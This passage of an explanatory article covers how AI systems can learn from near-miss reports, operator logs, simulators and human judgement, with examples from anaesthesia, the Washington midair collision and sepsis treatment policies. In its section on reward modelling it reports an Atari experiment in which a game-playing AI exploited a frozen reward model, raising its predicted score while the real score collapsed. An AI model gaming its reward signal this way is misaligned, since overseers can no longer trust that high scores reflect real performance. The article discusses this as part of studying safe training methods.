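The details people do include may be wrong. The FAA warns that nobody investigates most ASRS reports, and that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data.

People who write near-miss reports also know how the event ended. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that historical events seemed more predictable to people who knew the outcome than to people who did not. A writer can describe a dip in blood pressure as "the first sign" even if it looked like a dozen others at the time. An AI trained on such reports might learn to rely on clearer early signs than emergencies actually have.

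NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* argues that this problem is worse in accident investigations. Investigators reason backwards from incomplete facts, and surviving crew members may be afraid to admit mistakes. Confidential reports of lesser incidents encourage people to be honest, but their writers still know the outcome.

Hindsight also affects the people who analyse reports. Schulz and colleagues had two experts read 200 consecutive German cases, identify the critical action in each and then look for an error in situation awareness, meaning what the person noticed, understood and expected. The experts found such an error in 163 cases (81.5%). In 76 of these someone had failed to notice something, in 63 they had misunderstood the situation and in 24 they had misjudged what would happen next. However, the study had no comparison group of uneventful operations, in which staff may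 overlook just as much without consequences.

The experts agreed on whether there had been an awareness error in 90% of cases, but on the type of error in only 66.9%. Cohen's kappa corrects these figures for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It was 0.69 for the first judgement and 0.48 for the second, where 1 means perfect agreement.

This disagreement matters for anyone who uses a language model to sort reports. Automated processing is common enough that NASA asked in 2026 for input from people who run scripts on downloads from its *ASRS Database Online*. Matching the analysts' codes, an obvious standard for testing a model, would only show that it interprets narratives as the analysts do. If two experts agree on the type of error two thirds of the time, a model that matches one of them two thirds of the time is doing about as well as the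 other expert. To test whether the model has identified what really happened, researchers need radar tracks, flight recorders or anaesthesia records.

### What people choose to report

*Composition and risk assessment of perioperative patient safety incidents reported by anesthesiologists* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) examines voluntary reports at a large Beijing hospital. *Critical incidents during anesthesia* (Bielka, Kuchyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a six-month audit at 13 Ukrainian hospitals. *An analysis of near misses identified by anesthesia providers* (Lipshutz, Caldwell and colleagues, 2015) uses three years of reports from a medical centre in San Francisco.

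| | Reports | Anaesthetics | Reports per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 847 | 452,974 | 1.9 |
| Ukraine | 188 | about 20,100 | 9.35 |
| San Francisco | 1,811 | 63,818 | 28.4 |

The Beijing figure falls to 1.7 without duplicates and reports that had nothing to do with anaesthesia.

The three systems counted different things, so these figures do not show that anaesthesia is 15 times as dangerous in San Francisco as in Beijing. The Ukrainian audit used a list of incidents, such as systolic pressure below 70 or the loss of more than a litre of blood, and left out anything that happened during recovery. Beijing's reports included hoarseness after surgery and poor communication between teams. Almost half of San Francisco's near misses involved equipment.

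The effort to collect reports also differed. The Ukrainian researchers put a link to the form in every operating room and regularly reminded anaesthetists to use it. But even their audit relied on voluntary, anonymous reports, so 9.35 is not the true rate against which to measure Beijing's shortfall. For any one definition of an incident,

reports = incidents × share of incidents that people report

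and the database contains only the left-hand side. Bielka and colleagues cite research in which reporting systems detected 7–15% of incidents. If that were true in Beijing, the real rate would be between 12 and 27 per 1,000, but nobody knows whether it is.

A worse problem for machine learning is that the share of incidents reported varies by kind. The Beijing reports include only eight errors in preparing or giving drugs. Zhang and colleagues cite another study that found one reported drug error for every 133 anaesthetics. At that rate, the Beijing reports would have included about 3,400. They suggest that doctors often fail to notice such errors or think them too minor to report. An engineer who used the Beijing reports to decide how often each problem should appear in training would leave out drug errors almost entirely.

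### The close approaches near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated, could compare people's reports of earlier close approaches with automatic records. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gives several counts:

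| Source | What it counted | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports, 2020–2024 | Close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes | 1.5 |
| Radar, 2018–2025 | Helicopters on two routes within 500 feet of aeroplanes using the airport | 5.6 |
| Collision-avoidance systems, 2023–2025 | Alarms telling a crew to climb or descend | 15 |
| FAA risk-detection system, 2021–2024 | Helicopters and aeroplanes within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 390 |

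The last row amounts to 15,214 encounters during 944,179 commercial flights to or from the airport, according to Michigan Public (2025). In 85 of those encounters, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Pilots coincidentally also filed 85 reports, but those reports cover a different period and follow no fixed definition.

Automatic systems recorded about 260 encounters for every pilot's report. Many were probably not near misses, because controllers often let helicopter pilots keep clear of an aeroplane by sight, and a pilot who was doing so successfully had nothing to report. Other pilots may never have noticed the other aircraft. The true number of near misses therefore lies between the two counts and depends on how close is too close. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA adopt an objective definition of a near miss and publish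 a database of encounters that meet it.

Automatic detection also depended on human judgement. Between June 2022 and May 2025, the FAA's system produced 874 preliminary reports for the area. Reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers had reported several close calls. Homendy notes that the reviews focused largely on whether anyone had broken a rule. An AI trained on those classifications would have learned that there were no near midair collisions around Reagan airport.

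An imitator trained on the control tower's logs would have had a similar problem. None of the 15,214 encounters ended in a collision, so the controllers' handling of them would have looked like thousands of successful demonstrations. On the night of the accident, the controller twice approved the helicopter crew's request to keep clear by sight, which was a routine decision. Engineers could have seen from proximity data that this routine left little margin.

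NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach as the first part of the probable cause. A helicopter flying over the river's eastern shore at the route's maximum height would have passed about 75 feet below an aeroplane on a normal approach to that runway. Even a perfect controller could not have removed this hazard, and no log of controllers' actions contains the decision to put the route there.

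### Choosing scenarios and building tests

The reports are good at showing people who design simulated emergencies what can happen and what it looks like, and these designers don't need to know exactly how often it happens. The 684 cardiac arrests in webAIRS include 424 that began with the heart or circulation, 88 caused by anaphylaxis and 72 caused by problems with the airway, breathing or inhaled stomach contents. Almost a third (207) happened within ten minutes of the first anaesthetic drugs, and 203 of the patients died.

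The details in these reports are more useful than the totals. A reflex that slows or stops the heart caused 88 cardiac arrests, 23 of them after surgeons inflated the abdomen with gas. Low blood pressure led to 13 arrests during the maintenance of anaesthesia, five of them while staff were changing the patient's position. A simulation centre could stage both situations, although, as Bright and colleagues stress, nobody can calculate the incidence of cardiac arrest from voluntary reports.

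The Washington data suggest scenarios for controllers in the same way. Two thirds of the close encounters happened at night, and in half of them the helicopter may have been above its permitted height, according to Axios' *NTSB "urgently" recommends permanent helicopter traffic restrictions near DCA* (2025). In the accident, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the airliner, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words. A simulator could stage a night approach with a helicopter flying too high and an instruction that only partly gets through.

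Engineers can also use reports to test an imitator, by reconstructing the situation up to the critical action and checking what the imitator does next. In another German case, an anaesthetist connected a syringe that he believed contained remifentanil, but nobody had added the drug. The patient's heart rate and blood pressure rose, and deepening the anaesthesia did not help. This case would be a good test of whether the imitator checks the syringe or keeps raising the dose.

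Tests based on near-miss reports have two weaknesses. First, many of the reports are public, so a language model may have been trained on the case and its explanation. To avoid this, engineers can use reports published after the model's training data ends, or change the details. Second, people choose what to report, so a system that passes 95 of 100 tests will not necessarily fail 5% of the time at work. A failed test is more informative, because it identifies a real kind of event that the system cannot handle.

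### Finding the event in the log

An engineer can use a report to find the relevant part of the log, which can supply the measurements and times the report leaves out. Together they may contain a usable demonstration. Zhang and colleagues did part of this when they added information from anaesthesia records to the Beijing reports. This was impossible in San Francisco because the reports were anonymous and contained nothing that could identify the patient. Lipshutz and colleagues could not check the causes reporters had given.

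The same difficulty arises in aviation when reports omit the day. A report of a close approach near Reagan airport that gave only the month could refer to any of about 390 recorded encounters. Heights and directions in the narrative would narrow the search, though pilots' estimates may be wrong.

It is better to match the report to the log before anyone removes the identifying details. A hospital could save the hour of monitor and pump readings around an incident on the day someone reports it, then remove the names from both records together. Speed matters because the log may not be kept for long. The NTSB found that an aircraft that set off a collision alarm can be difficult to identify months later, and recommended notifying everyone involved while the data still exist.

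Reports can also reveal errors in the log. In a third German case, staff had mixed up two syringes, so the pump set for propofol was giving remifentanil and vice versa. Pumps record the drug selected, so an imitator trained on that log would have learned from the wrong doses of both. A single report can show which part of the log to correct or discard, though a shortage of reports does not mean that the log is accurate.

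### Learning from recoveries

Reports of recoveries can provide examples of how to get out of trouble, which routine logs mostly lack. But researchers often select the reports with the worst outcomes, which leaves out the recoveries.

Bright and colleagues excluded patients who came close to cardiac arrest but needed neither chest compressions nor an electric shock. They did notice that anaesthetists had commonly given small, early doses of adrenaline, between 50 and 200 micrograms, to those whose blood pressure stayed low despite treatment, and that these patients had not gone on to arrest.

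This is a promising clue, but it doesn't prove that the adrenaline worked. If 80% of the patients who avoided an arrest had received it early, and so had 80% of similar patients who had one, early adrenaline would have made no visible difference. Researchers would need to compare the two groups and allow for how ill the patients were. Matched logs would help because they record how low the patient's blood pressure was when the anaesthetist gave the drug.

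Some recoveries also involve actions that a log would not record. In 22 of the 88 reflex arrests, the patient recovered without chest compressions. Fifteen responded to atropine or a similar drug and three to adrenaline. In the other four, the heartbeat returned once the stimulus stopped, for instance when a surgeon stopped pulling on an organ. A drug record would show no treatment in those four cases, and a model trained on it might learn to wait. The narrative includes the missing action, which may be asking the surgeon to stop.

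ASRS makes recoveries easier to find because its analysts code how events ended. The light-aircraft record that the FAA reproduces is coded both "Regained Aircraft Control" and "Aircraft Damaged", so an engineer would still have to decide whether the recovery was good enough to copy.

Finally, a near miss may have ended well by luck. If a simulator can reproduce the situation, engineers can start it just before the person acted and run it many times with and without the action:

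benefit of the action = share of runs that end in harm without it − share that end in harm with it

A recovery is worth copying if its benefit is large. If the benefit is close to zero, the aircraft would probably have missed each other without the last-second instruction in the log, so the instruction should not be credited with the miss. This check is practical for aircraft and many grid events, but it is much harder for patients because simulators can't yet reliably predict how a particular person would have responded to a different dose.

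## When can people only judge the result, and what does learning from that require?

Operator logs, simulator sessions and near-miss reports help an AI learn by imitation only if they record somebody taking the right action. For some tasks, nobody can demonstrate the right action, or nobody knows which recorded actions were right, but people can still judge whether the result was good.

### Why some tasks have no demonstrator

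Sometimes there are too many options for a person to search, as with power grid topology, where researchers copied search programs instead of operators.

Other tasks are too fast for people to demonstrate. A car's anti-lock brakes release and reapply the pressure on a wheel several times a second to keep it from skidding. Drivers can't do this with their feet, so recordings of their driving don't include it. But anyone can measure the stopping distance and check whether the car stayed straight.

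In medicine, doctors often learn the result of a treatment too late for it to guide their decisions. Sepsis is a severe infection that makes organs fail, and doctors decide every few hours how much fluid and vasopressor to give. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out that a patient may die days after these decisions, and that quicker signs such as blood pressure may not predict survival well. Many records show how doctors treated sepsis, but nobody can say with confidence which records show the right doses.

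Finally, people may want better performance than any human can demonstrate. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo won a game against the Go champion Lee Sedol with a decisive 37th move that no human expert would have recommended. A program that only copied experts would have been very unlikely to play it.

### The 2018 case for learning from judgements

Leike and colleagues proposed reward modelling for tasks where people can only judge the result. A person gives feedback on what the AI does, for instance by choosing the better of two attempts. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict this feedback. Reinforcement learning then trains the AI to get high scores from the reward model, while the person keeps judging new attempts.

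In the proposal, Leike and colleagues assume that judging a result is often easier than producing it. For example, finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start can take impractically long, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route. They acknowledge that judging a bare yes-or-no answer takes as much work as answering the question, unless the answer comes with an explanation to check. Some results are also too technical or too delayed for an unaided person to judge, and for these they suggest that AI systems trained on simpler tasks could help.

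They were less optimistic about imitation. Even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, except for what it gains by acting faster and more consistently. They expected other methods to outperform imitation in the long term, though imitation might be a useful intermediate step.

Developers have since widely used human feedback to train language models. But an AI can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. In an experiment on Atari games that Leike and colleagues cite, researchers stopped updating the reward model and trained a new player against it. The score predicted by the reward model kept rising while the real score collapsed. More human feedback during training can correct such errors, but only after the player has found them, which is harmless in a video game.

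### When a failure cannot be undone

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that trial and error works only if catastrophe is impossible, because it has to cause the failures it learns from. Theorists usually rule out catastrophe by assuming either that every action is reversible or that the learner gets a fresh start after each run, which is possible with simulated patients but not with real ones.

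Even a developer willing to cause accidents would learn little from them if they were rare. As Plaut and colleagues note, people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. Suppose one policy causes an accident once in a million trials and another causes accidents twice as often. After 100,000 trials of each, there is a 74% chance that neither has had an accident, so the results would usually give no reason to prefer the safer one.

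It also takes a very long time to show that a system is safe. If the true accident rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ about 3/p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without an accident. A hospital doing 50,000 operations a year would need 60 years. If one accident happened, it would take about 4.7 million trials. The trials also have to resemble the system's future work, and retraining the system may make earlier trials irrelevant.

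Developers can avoid much of this danger and delay by training the system in a simulator, or by estimating from old records how well it would have done.

### Practice in a simulator

A simulator is useful only if the world in it reacts to the AI. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's driverless taxi company, explains that replaying recorded traffic isn't enough, because the other cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the AI driver does. If the AI brakes early, the recorded car behind may drive through it. In a closed-loop simulation, the other cars respond, so the AI can learn from the effects of its own decisions.

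The rule of three still applies, but it puts an upper limit only on the accident rate in the simulator. If the simulator leaves out black ice, a billion simulated journeys without an accident are no evidence about black ice. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Raquel Urtasun, who runs the self-driving company Waabi, argues that companies should have to prove that their simulators are realistic. Waabi scores its own simulator at 99.7% for realism, based on how closely the AI's driving in simulation matches its driving in the real world. The remaining 0.3% is very large compared with one in a million, although it is not an accident rate.

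Doctors have no comparable simulator for sepsis, so researchers who want to test a new treatment policy without risking patients have turned to old records.

### Scoring a new policy on old records

Offline reinforcement learning can produce a policy that differs from what the people in the records did. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well that policy would have worked, usually by importance weighting, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the policy would have chosen.

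Suppose doctors gave drug A to 80 of 100 similar patients and drug B to the other 20. Of those who received A, 60 survived (75%), and of those who received B, 18 survived (90%). A new policy would give A to 20% of such patients and B to 80%. Each patient's weight is

weight = new policy's probability of the recorded treatment / doctors' probability of it

This is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for A and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for B. The estimated survival rate under the new policy is therefore

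(60 × 0.25 + 18 × 4) / 100 = 87%

This is correct if the doctors chose between the drugs without using information missing from the records. If they gave B to patients who looked healthier, B will seem better than it is.

The estimate also depends heavily on the 20 patients who received B, who have 80% of the total weight. A standard measure of this problem is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

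Here it is about 31, so the estimate is roughly as reliable as one from 31 equally weighted patients.

The problem gets much worse when treatment involves many decisions, because the weights for each decision multiply. Suppose the new policy makes one definite choice at each decision, and doctors make the same choice half the time. After 13 decisions, only one patient in 8,192 will have received exactly what the policy recommends, and all the others will have a weight of zero.

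Gottesman and colleagues found this problem in real sepsis records. Of the 3,855 patients in their test data, an average of only 25 had any weight in evaluating the learned policy. Those 25 were not typical, since they averaged just 3.7 four-hour intervals in intensive care, while patients overall averaged 13. Even for a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice, only 167 patients had any weight.

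One estimate ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above the doctors' own care. That estimate was based only on patients who had received neither treatment, most of whom had not been very ill. Another method, which predicts results from a model of the patients, gave an estimate so optimistic that it implied nobody would die.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to improve on doctors' recorded decisions is the AI Clinician, presented in 2018 by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups and defined 25 possible treatments for each four-hour period by combining five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor. The program earned 100 points if a patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died.

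The researchers built 500 versions, chose the one with the best cautious estimate, and tested it on 79,073 intensive care admissions at 128 other hospitals. Importance weighting gave it a value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to its recommendations were the least likely to die.

That last result is weaker evidence than it looks. Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, had warned about this problem a few months earlier. They found the same pattern for a policy that never treated anyone and for one that chose doses at random. Doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, so patients whose doses were furthest from the no-treatment policy's dose of zero died more often. The random policy produced a similar pattern because most of the dose levels it chose from were small compared with the largest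 doses doctors gave.

In a 2019 critique of the AI Clinician, Jeter and colleagues found that giving no drugs usually scored better than the doctors' care, and they suspected that the system's own score had the same flaw. The developers replied in Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, that their system could not amount to a no-treatment policy because it recommended vasopressors more often than doctors gave them. They also objected that the critics had trained a different model on only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments.

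The reply addresses the criticism that the AI Clinician simply avoids treatment, but it doesn't show that the system's score is reliable. The developers wrote that little can be inferred where the system's policy differs from the doctors', and any improvement on the doctors would have to come from those cases. They had tried to keep the system close to current practice, and in 513 of the 750 groups, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. But if doctors choose a treatment 10% of the time, only one patient in 1,000 will receive it three times in a row. Testing the system at other hospitals made it less likely that the best of 500 versions had scored well by chance, but it did not solve the problem of having so few patients who repeatedly received the recommended treatment.

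The developers also stressed that the system was nowhere near ready for use on patients, so both sides could agree that it needed to be tested with doctors using it.

### What has happened since

Off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a policy would do using data collected under a different one, can still be unreliable. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does not use it for sepsis because an obviously bad policy can score very well. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) tested several policies on 500 patients and reports an effective sample size of 1.9 for one that used a language model, with a single patient accounting for two thirds of the total weight.

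OVISS, a 2025 study, used records of more than 14,000 patients to learn when to start the drug vasopressin. It estimated that following its policy would reduce the odds of death by 19%. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, praise its tests on three other sets of records but note that it left out important influences, such as which antibiotics patients received and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. They make no new estimate but cite earlier randomised trials of this type of drug, which together found only a 5% reduction in the risk of death, a result also consistent with no effect. Both results could be right, since OVISS examined the timing of treatment, which is a different question.

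A randomised trial could settle part of the question. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes one at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternates between starting vasopressin early and waiting until the dose of other vasopressors is four times as high, and the researchers compare deaths within 28 days. This is trial and error on real patients, but doctors already start vasopressin at different points, and the treating clinicians can depart from the assigned strategy.

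Average results can also hide a weakness in the cases where help matters most. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested another sepsis system on the records of 6,928 patients. Estimates using importance weighting favoured the system's recommendations over the doctors' decisions overall, but favoured the doctors among patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems. The doctors' advantage in this group could have been chance, but the system did significantly worse relative to the doctors in this group than among the other patients.

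### Judging outcomes, courses of action and proposals

People can judge what happened to a patient, how the system treated the patient over several days, or a dose the system has proposed but nobody has given. Each kind of judgement catches different mistakes.

Judging the outcome can reveal harm that nobody expected. If patients on a treatment die more often, counting deaths will eventually show it, even if every doctor approved of the treatment. But a patient may survive bad care or die despite good care, so the count has to include many patients.

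Judging a whole course of action can catch a dangerous decision that happened to turn out well. The NATS instructors, for example, failed programs that had kept every aircraft apart. An expert can also point to the decision that was wrong, so the system learns more from each case than it would from a single verdict on the result. But the expert has to understand the task well enough to recognise danger, and knowing how the case ended may influence their judgment.

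Human judgment can prevent harm only if people judge a proposal before the system acts on it. Leike and colleagues suggest dividing a system into two parts, one that writes a plan people can read and one that carries it out after the user has had a chance to approve it. They also suggest asking people about imagined situations, so that the reward model learns to reject disasters that have never happened. A planning system can then check each option against the reward model before acting. The weakness is that reviewers have to predict the consequences of a proposal, and a Go expert reviewing AlphaGo's moves, for example, might have rejected its best one.

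Sivaraman and colleagues tested how well doctors judge an AI's treatment advice. They gave 228 intensive care physicians complex sepsis cases, most with advice from the AI. Five experts had already scored the possible treatments. Always following the AI's single recommendation would have selected the best treatment in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3%, often by adjusting poor advice slightly instead of rejecting it.

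This is encouraging, but physicians without advice chose the best treatment 47.1% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. Seeing a recommendation made physicians about 19 percentage points more likely to choose that exact treatment, with no clear difference between good and poor advice. Physicians therefore caught many of the AI's mistakes but accepted others. Nobody treated a real patient, so the study relied on the experts' opinion of which treatment was best.

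Researchers planned a study of the AI Clinician that would collect similar judgements in real intensive care units. According to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 pilot study*, doctors at two London hospital trusts would say whether each suggested dose was too high or too low, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give it. *AI Clinician XP2* lists the study's status as unknown and was last updated in February 2023.

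The best kind of judgement depends on why the task has no demonstrator. If there are too many options to search, reviewing proposals works well, because software can check a grid arrangement before anyone uses it. If the actions are too fast for anyone to approve each one, engineers have to judge whole test runs and approve the controller in advance. Delayed results are harder, because a doctor who doesn't know which dose is best can rule out only the clearly dangerous ones. If the task requires better performance than any human's, reviewers risk rejecting actions that would be an improvement, unless a simulator or other test can show what those actions lead to.

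### Driving combines the methods

Driving has good demonstrators, but they rarely record how to avoid a crash. Developers therefore often train a system to imitate people first and then improve it by reinforcement learning in a simulator. *DriveDPO* (2025) describes an early version called BC-SAC, which started from an imitator and improved it in a simulation built from real driving data. One general way to combine the two is to train for

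(average score in simulation) + λ × (average log-probability of the recorded human actions)

where λ sets how much weight the human recordings receive. The recordings teach the system ordinary driving, and the simulated score teaches it which mistakes matter most.

Researchers still use this combination. *SimWAM* (2026) notes that imitation alone limits a system to behaviour people have demonstrated, and uses reinforcement learning to improve the system's planned paths. *CLEAR* (2026) starts with a model that has learned from human driving to choose a series of points for the car to pass through, then uses reinforcement learning in the CARLA driving simulator to teach it to adjust those points. Adjusting the points keeps what the model learned from people, whereas learning to control the steering and pedals directly would fit poorly with it.

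Waymo also combines several sources of feedback. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an AI driver, a simulator where it trains, and a "Critic" that evaluates its driving and finds weaknesses. Thirumalai of Waymo warns in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) against relying on a single AI system for everything, because a car on the road has no refresh button.

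By September 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the reduction as a percentage, which implies about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study covering about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

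These figures cover the whole system, including its sensors and the choice of where it drives, so they don't show how much the combined training contributed. But they are evidence that judging outcomes can work on real roads when there are enough outcomes to count. With about 185 injury crashes, chance would shift the total by only about 15% either way.

Deaths are much harder to measure. If human drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 80 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it does better, or about 380 million miles if it had one. Waymo's total is only now reaching that range, and its software has changed many times over those miles.

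## When can a learner act alone, and when must it ask?

When one mistake can kill, it is too late to judge an action after seeing its result. A system can avoid some of these mistakes by asking a mentor before it acts, but if it asks about every decision, the mentor might as well do the job alone. Theorists have therefore looked for rules for when a system should ask, and have proved that, under certain conditions, it can ask less and less often and still be nearly as safe as its mentor.

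### Asking when plausible models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that learns while it works and never gets a fresh start. It begins with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator. Each model is a complete policy, with a weight that represents how plausible it is. The imitator then repeats four steps:

1. Update the weights. Whenever the demonstrator chooses an action, multiply each model's weight by the probability it gave to that action, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. The imitator's own actions don't count as evidence, so it can't repeat the error of the lever-pulling imitator that learned from its own guesses.
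2. Keep the plausible models. Rank the models by weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model above it. Engineers choose α, and a smaller α keeps more models.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it.
4. Ask the demonstrator with the probability left over.

Suppose a controller has to turn an aircraft left or right, and two models of her remain plausible:

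| | Left | Right | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The imitator needs roughly 20 answers to rule out model B if model A is correct, the models start with equal weights, and α is 0.01. It asks 30% of the time, so getting those answers takes about 70 decisions. After that, it stops asking and turns aircraft left 90% of the time.

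The imitator asks for help when its models disagree, not whenever the demonstrator is hard to predict. If every plausible model gives left and right a probability of 0.5, the imitator picks one at random without asking. That is fine if the controller really has no preference. But when the recording missed the horn, the driver also appeared to slow down at random, and this imitator would copy her without asking.

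### What the proofs guarantee

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda assume that the true demonstrator is on the list, with a starting weight of w. The chance that the imitator ever drops the true model is then at most α/w. The probability of asking also shrinks, because on average

sum over all decisions of (probability of asking)³ ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³

where A is the number of possible actions. The imitator may never stop asking completely, but the sum can stay finite only if questions become rare.

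Their main result is that events that would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge have a limited probability with the imitator in charge, and this limit falls to zero as the demonstrator's own probability does. The reason is fairly simple. While the true model is on the shortlist, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Asking adds only the demonstrator's own choices, so for a single decision

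overall probability of an action ≤ demonstrator's probability × (1 + probability of asking)

If model A is correct, the aircraft turns right 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 13% of the time, compared with 10% for the controller alone. An action the controller would never take still has a probability of zero. The proof also requires an action to have the same effects whoever chose it, which would not hold if pilots questioned a machine's instructions more than a person's.

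These guarantees are extremely weak in practice. With two possible actions, a starting weight w of 0.1 and an α of 0.001, there is a 1% chance of dropping the true model. The limit on the sum is about 500 billion, so the imitator could ask about every one of its first 500 billion decisions. Over 200 decisions, the limit on the probability of a bad event is below 100% only if the demonstrator's own chance of causing it is less than about 1 in 10^118,000. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on w is a weakness and suggest letting the demonstrator make all the early decisions, which would usually raise the true model's weight quickly.

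Their toy experiment went much better than the guarantees require. A simulated travel agent recommended restaurants to three clients, choosing four yes-or-no features each time, such as whether the restaurant had a Michelin star. The imitator considered 531,441 possible models of the agent. A client quit if the recommendations fitted some other set of tastes 100 times better than their own. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client quit, and the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run. Clients wanted a recommendation in only three eighths of the steps, so it asked for help with roughly 4% of recommendations. But the true agent was always among the models considered, and even though none of the 60 clients quit, the loss rate could still be about 5%.

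For a realistic job, the list of models would be far too long to compute with. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, call it an open question how to approximate the method. A group of separately trained models might replace the list, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities. Networks trained on the same hospital's log could easily miss some. If the log contains no swapped syringes, for example, the networks may all agree on a dose that is wrong when someone has swapped the syringes.

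### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut and colleagues, whose 2024 paper criticised trial and error, do without a list of weighted models of the world. Let safe(x, a) be the chance that action a in situation x avoids a catastrophe at that step, if none has happened before. The learner's objective is the product of these chances over all T decisions:

chance of avoiding catastrophe = safe(x₁, a₁) × safe(x₂, a₂) × … × safe(x_T, a_T)

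A learner that is 99.9% safe at each of 1,000 decisions has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them, even though its average safety per decision looks excellent. Plaut, Zhu and Russell measure the added risk as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. When the learner asks for help, it sees what the mentor would do, but it never observes these chances.

A proof shows that, in the worst case, any learner whose rate of asking for help falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. Suppose the possible situations lie along a line with 10,000 sections, and a coin toss has decided whether left or right is safe in each section. The mentor knows every answer and never fails. A learner that asks the mentor 1,000 times in a million decisions gets no information about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there, and it guesses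 wrong about 450,000 times. Even if each wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000, the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

### When advice carries over

Two assumptions make the problem solvable. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn. For example, there may be a number d such that a learner told the right answer after every guess can always make at most d mistakes. The coin-toss world has no such limit, because it can have any number of sections.

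The other assumption is local generalisation, which means that the mentor's advice in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one:

|safe(x, mentor's action in x) − safe(x, mentor's action in x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

L is a fixed number that limits how quickly advice can become dangerous as the situation changes. Suppose a controller said "turn left" when two aircraft were 20 miles apart, and they are now 19.5 miles apart. If L is 0.001 per mile, following the old advice adds at most 0.0005 to the risk.

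The learner keeps weights on the candidate policies and uses them to propose an action. It occasionally asks the mentor at random and uses the answers to correct the weights. It also asks whenever the proposed action is unfamiliar, meaning the mentor has never recommended it in a sufficiently similar situation. The random questions limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the familiarity check limits how dangerous each mistake can be. As the planned run length T grows, the added risk and the rate of asking both go to zero. The designer chooses the familiarity threshold based on T, with a stricter threshold for longer runs, so this result doesn't mean that the learner becomes safer as a run goes on.

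The need to ask can decline very slowly. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the guaranteed upper limit on how often the learner asks shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the length of the run. With only ten numbers, halving that limit would take a run about 4 trillion times as long.

### When actions change what comes next

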